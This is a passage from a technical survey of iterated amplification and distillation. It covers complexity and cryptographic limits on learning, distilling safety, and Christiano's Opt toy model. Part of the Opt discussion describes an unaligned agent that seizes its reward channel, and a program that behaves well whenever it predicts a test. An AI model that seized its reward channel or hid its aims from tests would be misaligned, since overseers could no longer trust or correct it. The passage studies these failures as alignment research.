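A faster schedule reached 10-by-10-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. But in the faster runs on addition and copying, the researchers decided how far ahead the network could safely label by checking its accuracy against true answers, which would not be possible in the loops IDA is meant for. They also had an exact measure of difficulty, such as the number of digits, which most real questions lack.

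The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Zhang and Parkes (2023) that more closely resembles IDA. In each round, their model worked out longer sums step by step and then learned to give the answers directly. The model progressed from 6-digit to 24-digit addition.

### Decomposition in language models

Recent experiments give the model more of H's work but usually keep an outside check. In *LADDER* (2025), a language model writes easier variants of an integral, then easier variants of those, until it reaches some it can solve. It then learns from its attempts through reinforcement learning, with a program checking the answers. This raised a small Llama model's accuracy on undergraduate integration problems from 2% to 82%. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026) trains a model both to split problems and to solve the parts, and rewards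 it when the final answer matches an answer key. Both methods use decomposition to make learning easier but rely on the outside check for correctness.

Even a perfect checker doesn't ensure open-ended progress. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) used a small language for transforming strings, in which an interpreter can verify any solution exactly. Training on verified solutions helped in every round, but the gains did not accelerate, and the original model overtook the trained one when both were given enough attempts. In the 2018 experiments, X started with random answers, so everything it learned had to come through H's rules and lookups.

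Other researchers keep the decomposition when the model is in use. In *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025), Zhiyuan He found that standard transformers quickly lose accuracy on expressions nested more deeply than those in training, even when they can handle longer expressions without nesting. The paper's alternative reduces this loss by using one model to find a part that is ready to solve and another to replace it with its value. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that call themselves on subquestions, where each call is given only its own question and the replies to its subquestions. Both designs avoid having to fit a deep recursion into one call, but they lose the speed that distillation is meant to provide.

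*Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on mathematics problems without an answer key. For each problem that the model answers inconsistently, it writes three easier related problems and attempts each one eight times. The method keeps up to two of these on which at least six attempts agree. A fixed copy of the original model is then given the worked solutions to the easier problems and scores each word of a new attempt at the hard one. The model in training learns to match those scores without seeing the easier problems.

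Voting directly on the hard problems would have been unreliable. Of the 9,218 problems on which a four-billion-parameter model was unsure, 28% had no answer that reached half the votes, and the leading answer was wrong on 31% of the rest. Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which two attempts agree only if they agree at every step. If each of 20 independent steps has at most a 90% chance of being right, two attempts agree at most 12% of the time. Agreement is more common on the easier problems because they have fewer steps. They note that this simple model leaves out systematic errors.

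The trained model's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 41.0% to 54.2% without extended reasoning, and from 74.9% to 77.6% with it. A published method that used true solutions gained only 5.3 and 1.4 points, but it trained on much shorter attempts, many of which ended before reaching an answer. The two methods performed about equally well on another model family, where both used the same training settings. The scores are also somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best saved version of the model for each test, which can't be identified without the answers.

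Chen and colleagues found that seeing the easier problems did not make the original model solve the hard ones more often. In IDA, the gain would come from more accurate amplified answers, but that can't explain the gain here. They trained for one round with a fixed teacher, so their experiment does not test whether the gains would continue if each improved model became the next teacher.

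## Limits on what a learner can take from the amplified system

In the small-scale experiments, the researchers knew in advance that a network could learn each task. This is not guaranteed in general. Distillation has to train one fast model to reproduce the result of a whole tree of calls, and under standard assumptions in complexity theory, for some trees no efficient learner can do this.

### If the loop worked for every overseer

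The IDA loop almost certainly does not succeed in every case where H's rules are correct and the chains of subquestions are only polynomially long. Suppose that for every such polynomial-time H, some polynomial-time learner produced a good model within polynomially many rounds. The loop would then succeed on Trevisan and Vadhan's problem, which is among the hardest in PSPACE and which H can split with two calls per question. With self-correction added, the training run would be a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for that problem, and so for all of PSPACE. Such an algorithm almost certainly does not exist. This argument combines known results and is not a published theorem about IDA.

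Most complexity theorists believe that BPP does not contain PSPACE, but nobody has proved this. A proof would also show that P and PSPACE differ, because BPP contains P. The belief is safer than the more familiar one that NP-complete problems have no efficient randomized algorithm, because PSPACE contains NP.

The barrier applies even though the overseer for Trevisan and Vadhan's problem follows correct rules, makes only two calls per question and always reaches questions it can answer alone. Those properties are therefore not enough to prove that the loop works. A proof must also use some other property of H, such as its questions having a fast solution of a form the learner can find. The linear shuffle has this property, which is why the loop provably works there.

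The same argument also gives the stronger form of the barrier, in which the loop fails on the same task for all overseers. If BPP does not contain PSPACE, the loop fails on Trevisan and Vadhan's problem for every polynomial-time H and every polynomial-time learner, at infinitely many question lengths. Under this assumption, the answer to the impossibility question is yes. But the argument doesn't depend on decomposition or imitation, so every other efficient method, including reinforcement learning and hand-written programs, fails on the same problem. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer any of them to IDA.

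A pretrained model could contain information that no polynomial-time training run could have produced. If the learner starts from such a model, the barrier needs the slightly stronger assumption that the hardest problems in PSPACE have no polynomial-size circuits.

### Exponentially deep decompositions

If H's chains can be exponentially long, part of the barrier holds without any unproven assumption. Hubinger's proofs give a polynomial-time H for every problem in EXP, and some of those problems provably cannot be solved by any deterministic polynomial-time program.

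To construct one, list all programs and assign infinitely many question lengths to each. The correct answer to a question of length n is the opposite of the answer that the program assigned to n gives when run on that question for up to 2ⁿ steps. A polynomial-time program finishes within 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough, so it gets every question wrong at infinitely many lengths. If the learner is deterministic and the whole loop runs in polynomial time, the loop and its final model together form a deterministic polynomial-time program. They therefore get every question wrong at infinitely many lengths, even though HCH answers every question correctly.

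Even a perfect loop would need exponentially many rounds here, and the theorem shows that no learner can reliably skip them by generalizing. The theorem covers training runs that take their random numbers from an ordinary generator with a fixed seed, because such runs are deterministic. With true randomness, success for every H of this kind would put EXP inside BPP, which nobody has ruled out.

### Small programs that no efficient learner can find

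The loop might fail because no small model can give the right answers. Even if such a model exists, the loop can fail because finding it from examples may take too long.

Cryptography provides the clearest cases. A pseudorandom function f_k has a secret key k. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without it no efficient program can distinguish the function from one with random values, even if the program can query it at any point. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build such functions in the 1980s, and later work showed that the construction needs only a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

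No efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function, because it would provide an efficient way to tell the function from a random one, and by definition none exists. Suppose a learner trained on some values of a yes-or-no pseudorandom function f_k and then got 51% of new ones right. We could test an unknown function by training the learner on it and checking its predictions on 40,000 new inputs. If the function were random, the learner would score about 50%, with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, so a score of 51% would almost certainly mean the function was not random.

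The learner has enough data but not enough computation. If the key has 128 bits, the search learner described earlier needs fewer than 30,000 examples to reach an error of 0.5%. But it would have to search through 2¹²⁸ keys, which would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion keys per second.

This gives a simple overseer for whom the loop fails. H knows the key, and each question is a list of 64 strings, for which the right answer is "yes" if f_k equals 1 for an odd number of them. H has time to compute f_k only once, so H splits each list in half, asks the model about both halves, and answers questions about single strings without the model. These rules are correct, no chain has more than seven questions, and a short program that contains the key answers everything. Yet in the first round the learner cannot predict f_k on new strings, so its replies are no better than guesses, and they don't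 improve in later rounds. Like the PSPACE argument, this example follows from known theorems, and nobody designed it as a result about IDA.

Real overseers are not ciphers, and people choose ciphers precisely because nothing about them is learnable. The example refutes only the general claim that the loop finds a small correct model whenever there is one. It still matters how simple the unlearnable functions can be, and Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that they can be very simple. Their argument uses public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it:

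- An attacker encrypts many random bits with the public key. Each encrypted bit, paired with the original, is a training example for the decryption function.
- A small circuit containing the private key computes that function.
- A learner that did noticeably better than guessing on new examples would therefore break the encryption.

For encryption systems based on RSA and on factoring large numbers, Kearns and Valiant included some intermediate results of the calculation in each example. This leaves so little work that a short logical formula, or a neural network with a fixed number of layers, can finish the decryption. For any learner, whatever kind of program it outputs, learning to do this from examples is still as hard as breaking the system.

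In this setting the learner gets random examples, whereas an IDA learner can choose its questions. Choosing questions could help the learner, since some encryption systems can be broken by an attacker who can request decryptions. Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn even with chosen questions, but they usually need more complicated circuits.

Klivans and Sherstov later proved a similar result, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard. These problems ask for short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Under this assumption, no efficient learner can learn every function that checks whether all the weighted sums in a given set exceed their thresholds. A network with one hidden layer can compute such a function. The theorem requires the learner to work for any distribution of inputs, so learning may still be easy for particular distributions.

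### When a mostly correct model cannot be repaired

The proof for the permanent used a method that turns a model that is right on most matrices into one that is right on all of them. Two theorems suggest that no comparable method exists for NP-complete problems.

In the early 1990s, Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow proved that if an NP-complete problem had a repair like the one for the permanent, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. In such a repair, H chooses all its questions before seeing any reply, and each question alone is random in a way that does not depend on the real question. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of classes built on top of NP, each containing the one before, and most theorists believe that the classes never stop growing.

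The proof turns the repair into a way to show that a puzzle has no solution, which normally seems to need an exhaustive search. Suppose each run of the repair produces ten questions, each a random puzzle that has a solution half the time. A sceptic runs the repair 10,000 times on the disputed puzzle and gives all the questions to someone who claims this puzzle is unsolvable.

The sceptic then asks for at least 4,800 solutions in each of the ten positions and treats the remaining questions as unsolvable. About 5,000 of the 10,000 questions in each position should be solvable, with a standard deviation of 50, so the true number is almost never above 5,200. The other person cannot fake solutions, but can hide up to about 400 per position, or 4,000 in all. At least 6,000 of the 10,000 runs then contain only right answers, so a majority of runs give the right verdict on the disputed puzzle.

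The sceptic has to know in advance what share of random questions is solvable, but this takes only one number per position for each puzzle size. Given these numbers, every unsolvable puzzle would have a short, checkable proof that it is unsolvable. The collapse then follows from a known theorem.

Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan extended the result in 2006. In their version, the questions may depend on the real question, as long as the repair works with any solver that is right on most instances of some problem in NP. H must still choose all the questions before seeing the replies. No one has ruled out repairs that choose each question based on earlier replies.

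Given these theorems, a guarantee for every instance of an NP-complete problem will probably need a different kind of argument from the one that works for the permanent. The loop may still work on NP-complete problems, and H may not need a repair for "yes" answers, because H can ask for the solution and check it. Some of the hardest problems in PSPACE do have the same kind of repair as the permanent, even though PSPACE is the harder class.

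### The assumptions at the end of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a well-known assumption of complexity theory in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) said that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic puzzle, takes time at least 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Fortnow shares with Bill Gasarch, OpenAI's algorithm has a running time whose main factor is

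2 to the power of C · n · log log n / √(log n), for some constant C.

The improvement is slight. With C = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent falls to n/2 only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The running time still grows faster than any polynomial, and the algorithm gives nothing new for NP problems in general. None of the barriers above depends on ETH, so they all still hold. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found an elementary proof of the refutation, as Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

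P versus NP is still open, and a proof that P equals NP would remove most of the barriers. One-way functions would not exist, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, and the learner that searches every circuit would become fast. Only the arguments about PSPACE and EXP could survive. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) puts the chance that P and NP differ at 96%. He had earlier lowered it from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow advises against expecting AI to settle the question soon.

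One new theorem bears directly on the permanent. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP and VNP differ, which are the counterparts of P and NP for circuits that only add and multiply. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, such a circuit for the permanent of an n-by-n matrix needs a size of at least about

2 to the power of (log n)^(4/3), up to a constant factor in the exponent.

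If the model must be a circuit of this kind, working with ordinary numbers and exact on every matrix, no polynomial-size model computes the permanent, so the loop fails for every H and every learner. This result needs no unproved assumption. However, the bound is only just above polynomial. Ignoring the constant, it passes n³ only when n exceeds 2²⁷ (about 134 million). Real networks can also compare numbers and inspect their digits, and nobody knows whether this makes the permanent easy to compute.

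*Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists another result from OpenAI, a proof that randomness adds nothing to computations with very little memory. Many theorists expect that randomness also adds nothing to polynomial-time computations. If so, BPP equals P, and the PSPACE barrier assumes only that P and PSPACE differ.

The cryptographic assumptions are less settled. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected cryptographic systems, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses affect the problems Kearns and Valiant used. They said that the newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

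Those standards mostly rely on lattices, and Anthropic had separately published new attacks on lattice cryptography. The attacks need a quantum computer and exploit algebraic structure that designers add to make lattices efficient. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attacks are useful only when the structured parts are far larger than the 256 to 1,024 dimensions in use. A group of cryptographers estimated in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard versions.

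Klivans and Sherstov's theorem uses lattices without this structure. CIRG report that Anthropic found no better attack on these lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case that these problems are hard. Pseudorandom functions have the broadest support, because any one-way function is enough to build them. In practice, the cipher AES is a common stand-in for a pseudorandom function. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on AES, but only on versions with fewer rounds of scrambling than people use.

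| Assumption | What it would limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BPP does not contain PSPACE | Any efficient loop on the hardest PSPACE problems | Unproved |
| One-way functions exist | Learning every function with a small circuit | Unproved, and would imply P ≠ NP |
| RSA and factoring are hard | Learning short formulas and shallow networks | Unproved; possibly affected by undisclosed weaknesses |
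| Unstructured lattice problems are hard | Learning all networks with one hidden layer | Unproved; no better attack in Anthropic's results |
| The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse | Repair for NP-complete problems | Unproved |

### Learning from a model whose weights are visible

The hardness-of-learning results assume that the learner sees only questions and answers. In IDA, the developers can also look inside the model they are distilling. If the overseer in the list example were a program, the developers could read the key.

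*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) formalizes this advantage. PAC-distillation is PAC learning in which the learner also receives the complete source model, including its weights. It is never harder than PAC learning, because the learner can use the source model only to label examples.

Distilling a trained network is sometimes much easier than learning the same function from examples. Suppose a network has learned a function of 1,000 bits that depends on only ten of them. Finding those ten from noisy examples is thought to take around 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ operations. A distiller that can run the network on inputs of its choice needs only about 7,000 evaluations to find them and write out the function, ignoring constant factors and some further processing. It can do this without access to the network's weights, because it only needs to choose the inputs, which IDA allows.

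For decision trees, the weights do help. A decision tree checks one bit at a time, choosing each bit based on the results so far, until it reaches an answer. Finding the smallest tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, and querying the network does not remove the difficulty in general. Boix-Adserà assumes that the network represents each partial path of the tree linearly, so that some weighted sum of its neurons' activity equals 1 when the input follows that path and 0 otherwise. The distiller can then test which paths the network represents and assemble the tree from them. This takes polynomial time for uniformly random inputs, but for other inputs the time also grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. The method recovered trees from real networks that had learned to compute them.

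The theory also shows that if every source model has arbitrarily accurate counterparts among the target models, about log(1/δ)/ε examples are enough, however large the two classes are. For an error ε of 0.5% and a failure probability δ of 0.1%, this is about 1,400 examples, ignoring a constant. The earlier search learner needed about 200 million for circuits that take a million bits to describe. So few examples suffice here because only the distribution of questions is unknown. But the theorem does not limit the computation needed, and the cryptographic barriers concern computation.

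Being able to inspect the weights does not remove the PSPACE barrier, because a training run that inspects weights is still an efficient algorithm. A human overseer also has no weights to inspect. In the 2018 experiments, the imitator H′ stood in for the overseer, so the developers could have examined the entire amplified system. But H′ first had to learn from examples of the overseer's work.

Another difference is that Boix-Adserà turns a network into a simple tree, whereas IDA turns a composite of several calls into a single call. The composite could always serve as its own distilled model, but with two calls per question, its running time would at least double every round. A useful theorem for IDA would have to give conditions under which visible weights make it possible to avoid that growth.

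### Teachers that have not finished learning

A fully trained teacher can be harder to learn from than a partly trained one. *Progressive Distillation Induces an Implicit Curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu et al., 2025) shows this with sparse parity. The input has d bits, and the answer depends on whether an odd number of k particular bits are 1. With d = 100 and k = 6, there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose the six bits. Knowing five of them doesn't help predict the answer, because the sixth can always reverse it, so a learner gets little feedback on whether it is getting closer.

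A teacher that has solved the problem gives only these uninformative answers. But midway through its training, its answers correlate slightly with each of the six bits that matter. A student that learns first from this intermediate version can identify those bits, and then learn the exact rule from the finished teacher.

The theorem covers a small network trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps. If the network learns only from the finished teacher, it needs at least about dᵏ⁻¹ examples, where d is the number of bits. If it also learns from one intermediate version of the teacher, it needs about 2ᵏd²/ε² + k³ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the target error. For k = 6, doubling d multiplies the first number by 32 and the second by about 4.

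In the experiment, the teacher had 50,000 neurons in its hidden layer and the student had 100. The teacher's accuracy rose sharply after about 10 million training steps. Panigrahi and colleagues tried three intermediate versions of the teacher, from the beginning, middle and end of this rise. The student reached 100% accuracy only with the middle version, saved after 10.2 million steps. The correlations had not yet appeared in the earliest version and had faded in the latest.

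The student avoids the search only because the larger teacher has already done it. The lower bound also applies only to a restricted kind of learner. A program that treats the examples as linear equations can find the relevant bits from little more than 100 error-free examples, as the learner for the linear shuffle did. So the theorem describes a weakness of gradient descent that a better source of examples can remove.

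IDA may get some of the benefit by default, because when amplification and distillation run in parallel, the student learns from amplified answers that are still improving. But the theorem applies only if the imperfect answers reveal which parts of the input matter, and an early composite of H and a weak model might only add noise.

### Showing the learner the intermediate answers

Every amplified answer in IDA also comes with a record of the subquestions and replies used to produce it, which the learner can train on. Wies, Levine and Shashua proved that training on such intermediate results can make an unlearnable task learnable.

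For example, suppose the training data for sparse parity include the running result after each relevant bit. The learner then has to find only one new bit at a time, with 100 candidates at each of six steps. It can confirm each step before going on to the next, so it tests at most 600 possibilities instead of 1.2 billion. The theorem also applies to any other task that splits into polynomially many simple steps, each of which depends on a fixed number of earlier results.

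The drawback is that the trained model writes out the intermediate results when it answers, which is the work that distillation in IDA is supposed to remove. The method therefore suits a tree of subquestions small enough to write down, but not the exponentially large trees that make HCH powerful. The method is also consistent with the cryptographic barriers. In the list example, H computes f_k for a single string without asking any subquestions, so the record contains no intermediate results for the step the learner cannot imitate. Recording H's own calculation would help only by revealing the key or something equally useful.

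### Distilling safety

All of these methods are meant to produce correct answers on most questions. A developer might instead start with a system that needs a lot of computation but never takes a catastrophic action, and want one that needs less computation but is about as useful and equally safe. An informal attempt to find out when this is possible began with the question of whether a checker with much less time than the original system needs could accept a short proof of safety whenever the system's action on an input is safe, and never accept one when the action is catastrophic.

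An earlier result makes the idea more plausible. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed that if a large circuit has few layers and a regular layout, a powerful prover can convince a much faster checker of the circuit's output by answering the checker's questions.

The hope fails for circuits in general. Any yes-or-no computation can be written as a circuit in which "yes" means catastrophe. If the hope held, the checker could guess a short proof of safety, and the answer would be "no" if some guess worked and "yes" otherwise. The checker could then evaluate any large circuit with a short description in far less time than the circuit takes to run, which complexity theorists believe is impossible. The weaker goal of keeping the probability of catastrophe small also seemed unworkable, and the researchers marked the attempt as failed.

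Their argument rules out a method that works for every circuit, just as the PSPACE barrier rules out a loop that works for every overseer. A developer distilling one system could still prove it safe by using a specific property of that system, such as the distilled model being limited to a small set of permitted actions.

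## What safety costs compared with an unaligned system

So far the loop has counted as successful if it runs in polynomial time. A developer who could build an unsafe system instead will also ask whether the safe one is competitive. Christiano's *Aligning a toy model of optimization* sets up a very simple model for studying competitiveness.

### An unaligned agent in two calls

The model consists of the imaginary optimization box, which Christiano calls Opt. Its input is a program U that gives a score to every string of n bits, and its output is the string with the highest score:

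Opt(U) = argmax U(x), over all x in {0,1}ⁿ.

For strings of n bits, Opt takes only n times as much computation as running U once. At 100 bits, that is 100 runs, whereas trying every string would take about 10³⁰. If P and NP differ, nobody can build Opt, because it could quickly solve any logic puzzle by using U to score proposed solutions. Christiano calls Opt "vaguely similar" to modern machine learning, especially when the strings are programs.

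With Opt, a developer can build a powerful unaligned agent in three steps:

1. Collect data from many sensors, including a channel that delivers rewards.
2. Use Opt to find a program M that predicts the data well.
3. Use Opt to find a policy π that earns a high reward when it interacts with M.

If M and π are each a million bits long and each evaluation takes one second, the two calls take about 23 days. Christiano warns that such an agent, given a long time horizon and a reward channel that is hard to influence, may competently acquire influence to get its reward. Shah, summarizing the post, says more bluntly that the agent will try to seize control of the reward channel.

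An aligned system must acquire influence as effectively as an unaligned one, but use it to give people security and the resources to reflect, and must stay responsive to their instructions. Ideally, the overhead of alignment, as a proportion of the total, would shrink to zero as the models become more complex. At worst, it should be a constant factor. In the comments, Christiano also considers allowing a polynomial slowdown, a much weaker requirement. For example, if safety multiplied the time required by n, the 23 days would become more than 60,000 years.

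Christiano hopes to meet the requirement by using Opt to find a second policy, π⁺, that answers questions using everything π knows. People could then ask π⁺ what to do in each situation. Suppose π⁺ needs 10,000 bits more than π and takes as much compute to evaluate. The call to Opt that finds π⁺ then uses 1% more compute than one that finds π. If the 10,000 bits stay fixed while π grows, this overhead shrinks to zero. If the developer has to find π first, the process takes three calls instead of two, and the total compute rises by about half.

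The approach still needs a score U that rewards good answers, and an argument that a suitable π⁺ is only slightly more complicated than π. Christiano admits that the phrase "everything π knows" is imprecise. He uses it to mean roughly what an ideal reasoner would believe after learning that π achieves a high reward.

### Why IDA needs many calls

IDA trains a series of models, and in this setting each round needs its own call to Opt. A hundred rounds with million-bit models would take a hundred calls, compared with two for the unaligned agent. Each evaluation would also take more work, because it involves H and several calls to the previous model. Christiano therefore writes that IDA does not correspond to optimizing a single objective.

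For some overseers, though, one call to Opt is enough. Let U(X) be the share of questions on which X gives the same answer as Amplify^H(X). For one fixed shuffle of 64 cards, U can check all 4,096 questions. A program with a perfect score is a fixed point, and because every chain of subquestions ends, the only fixed point is the table of right answers. So if a correct program of n bits exists, Opt finds one. U runs X up to three times per question, so the call takes about three times as much computation as one that uses an answer key. This shortcut follows from the earlier uniqueness proof and does not appear in Christiano's post.

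It stops working if the chains are circular. In the arithmetic example, a program that gives the false answers 2 and 8 gets the same perfect score as one that gives the true answers.

A program with a nearly perfect score can also be wrong on most questions. Suppose the questions are about 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2⁹⁹ shuffles, and no n-bit program answers all of them correctly. A program could answer correctly for 1, 2 and 4 shuffles and say that the card has not moved for every larger number. It disagrees with H about 8 shuffles, where H combines two correct answers about 4. From 16 shuffles on, H combines two answers that the card has not moved and gets the same answer as the program. The program is therefore consistent on 99% of the questions and wrong on about 97%. A program that answers correctly up to 2⁹⁸ shuffles also disagrees with H once, so Opt does not favor it over the first program.

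Separate rounds avoid this problem because the previous model is already fixed, so a new model cannot improve its score by changing the answers that H will use to judge it.

### Smaller overseers

In reply to Dai, Christiano suggested how a series of calls might still be affordable. An n-bit policy could have copies of an n/2-bit policy as overseers, which in turn had copies of an n/4-bit policy, and so on. The lengths add up to

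n + n/2 + n/4 + … < 2n,

so if U costs the same at every stage, all the calls together cost less than twice as much as the last one.

The copies also take time to run. Suppose a policy's running time is proportional to its length, and each evaluation runs the new policy once and the half-sized policy b times. The total running time is at most (4/3)(1 + b/2) times that of finding the final policy without oversight. This factor is about 2.7 for two copies and 8 for ten, which is larger than Christiano's estimate but still constant.

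Doubling the policy's length each round allows few rounds, however. Ten doublings take a policy from 1,000 bits to about a million, but predicting a 100-bit machine by repeated halving takes about a hundred rounds. If each policy is g times as long as the last, all the calls together take less than g/(g − 1) times as much computation as the final one. With growth of 7% per round, a policy takes about a hundred rounds to go from 1,000 bits to a million, and the calls together take about 15 times as much computation as the final one. So a deep decomposition either needs enormous models or has a high overhead.

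The arithmetic also assumes that copies of a half-sized policy, together with H, can judge everything the larger policy does. If the larger policy has learned facts that none of the copies have learned, adding copies may not help. Christiano thought a solution was more likely to avoid amplification altogether.

### Small steps instead of a perfect search

Real training changes a model in many small steps, which makes IDA easier to incorporate. The current model can help compute the reward for the next step, so the developer does not need a complete training run for each round.

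Dai asked how anyone could know that a step that improves the model at its main task does not make it worse at evaluating. Christiano answered that the training task would be a mixture, perhaps half the work people care about and half the subtasks that come up in evaluation. The model might sometimes get worse at one half, but training would improve the weighted total. One difficulty he listed is that the subtasks keep changing as the model changes. Another is that learning both halves must not be much harder than learning the main task alone. A further risk, shown by the lazy program, is that a weighted total can look excellent while nearly all the answers are wrong.

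Christiano thought it would be only "slightly bad news" for real machine learning if nobody could align Opt. Small steps might be easier to align, and he proposed studying a simple model of them next. But a single step resembles generating some options and picking the best, so he would be surprised if people could align the steps but not that process.

Christiano also described a version of the problem in which Opt costs 2ⁿ evaluations, as a brute-force search does. Anyone could run this benchmark, although it would be terrible. It should be easier to compete with than the fast Opt, because a rival can change how the search works inside. A rival to the fast Opt has to use the box as it is, since no other method is as fast. If even the slow benchmark were unbeatable, Christiano would feel relatively pessimistic about aligning machine learning.

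### Searching for bad inputs

Given a policy π and a program that recognises bad behaviour, Opt can also search for an input on which π behaves badly. This search could catch mistakes that random tests miss, such as a failure on every two-card swap. A shuffle of 64 cards, a starting position and a number of shuffles take about 308 bits to write down, so Opt could find a wrong answer, if there were one, with about as much computation as 308 checks.

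Buck, a commenter on the post, pointed out that Opt cannot search in the same way for a policy with good worst-case behaviour. U would have to score each policy by its behaviour on its worst input, and finding that input takes another call to Opt. U cannot make that call, because it must be an ordinary program. In complexity terms, Opt can determine whether a given policy fails on some input, but not whether there is a policy that fails on no input.

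Even with a box that allowed nested calls, the search would take 10¹⁰ tests for million-bit policies and 10,000-bit inputs, 10,000 times as many as an ordinary search for a policy. A developer could instead alternate between finding a policy and finding an input that breaks it, but nothing in the model keeps the number of repetitions small.

Testing one finished policy takes much less compute. If a test takes as much compute as an evaluation in training, searching through 10,000-bit inputs adds 1% to the compute needed to find a million-bit policy. As Buck noted, the developer can then refuse to run any policy that has a bad input. In the worst case, the system does nothing, which is safe but not competitive.

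### Programs that hide their aims

Another commenter, Ofer, objected that the programs Opt returns might contain optimizers with goals of their own, and that such a program could behave well whenever it predicts a test. Christiano replied that the search covers every input, so it will find an input on which the program behaves badly if one exists, and that a program with no such input is not a problem.

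Christiano's reply works because Opt is stronger than any real search. For example, a program might misbehave only when its input includes the prime factors of some huge number. Opt would find that input as easily as any other, but no known efficient method on ordinary computers would find it, so a developer without Opt cannot rely on this reply.

Ofer then asked whether anyone could write the program that recognises bad behaviour. Opt cannot use a judgement that only human researchers can make, because U has to be a program. Christiano said he hoped to get such a program mostly by using Opt again, or by making the original search return a policy with helpful extra functions.

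The disagreement is ultimately about this test program. It is easy to write for shuffles, but a test for a transit plan would have to do much of what IDA was supposed to achieve. Opt must be given a reliable test of single inputs before it can provide a guarantee for all inputs.

### Whether to ignore cost at first

Dai suggested first trying to design an aligned AI that may use far more data or far more calls to Opt than an unaligned one. Failure at this easier task would be fairly strong evidence that a competitive version is impossible or beyond human abilities. It would also be useful to learn that nobody could tell whether a proposed design was aligned. Dai asked Christiano to sketch IDA or a similar scheme in terms of Opt so that people could look for flaws.

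Christiano asked what would count as a solution without the cost requirement, and whether imitating a human and running the imitation very fast would be allowed. Dai thought it would not, since an imitated human might have selfish goals. Christiano thought the problem without the cost requirement was worth working on but not a priority, because he did not expect it to be difficult for the same reasons as the problem with the requirement.

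Dai's proposal shows that the model defines cost exactly but not "aligned". Dai was not sure what would count as a solution even to the original problem. Proving that no aligned rival exists would require a definition of "aligned" that covers every possible design. The lack of such a definition may be why neither a solution nor an impossibility proof seems to have appeared since 2019.

### Agreement as a cost

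Safety may also require people to tell the system a great deal about what they want. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) measures this communication in bits. Its model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective is a function f from D possible states of the world to a score between 0 and 1. For example, f could be the quality of a transit plan, which depends on how many people will use each route.

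Each agent starts with its own probabilities for the states and some private information. The agents exchange messages and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They agree if, for every objective and every pair of agents, the pair's expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. Nayebi argues that because these agents are honest, perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, anything difficult for them will be at least as difficult in practice.

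Agreement does not mean being right. Two agents who share the same mistaken beliefs agree before they exchange a single message.

The main lower bound concerns the worst case. For some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communication needs at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε) bits.

In Nayebi's example, each agent has a private random number, and the objective is a scaled sum of all the numbers. If one of two agents sends t bits about its number, the chance that they agree to within ε is at most 2ε · 2ᵗ. To agree to within 0.01 with probability 95%, it must therefore send at least six bits.

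Nayebi then adds up this number of bits over all pairs of agents, which is where N² comes from. But the same message can serve many pairs. With 100 agents, adding up the pairs gives nearly 28,000 bits. Instead, 99 agents could each send 14 bits to the remaining one, which adds up the numbers and sends each of them a 14-bit total. This takes fewer than 2,800 bits and is accurate enough for everyone to agree. More generally, communicating through a central agent takes only about N · log(N/ε) bits per objective. The example therefore supports a factor of N rather than N², since every agent has to tell the others something about its own number. This objection doesn't apply to two agents, because they form only one pair.

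### The matching algorithms

Nayebi also shows that agreement is possible. The agents exchange messages until a linear program can find a single set of starting probabilities consistent with all their beliefs. They then continue from those shared probabilities with an agreement method that Aaronson published in 2005. The number of messages is at most on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term can be enormous, since 100 bits can describe 10³⁰ states. If two agents start with the same probabilities, they need only about 1/(δε²) messages per objective, however many states there are.

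Nayebi also proves a lower bound that grows with D, so it is closer to the algorithm's upper bound. It assumes that each bit can change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a fixed factor, and that the agents first find shared probabilities in a particular way. This proof also sums over pairs, so its N² factor has the same weakness.

For agents with limited computing power, one of Nayebi's examples has an upper bound of more than 10 to the power of 10¹³ steps, even with two agents, one objective and very loose standards of agreement. The bound is for one method of imitating ideal reasoners, so it does not show that agreement has to take that many steps.

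Agents who learn about each other by random sampling face a separate lower bound. If their beliefs differ only about an event of probability ν, they need about 1/ν samples to notice. When ν is tiny, this difference hardly affects the expected score, so it matters only if people need agreement about the rare event itself, as they might for a catastrophe.

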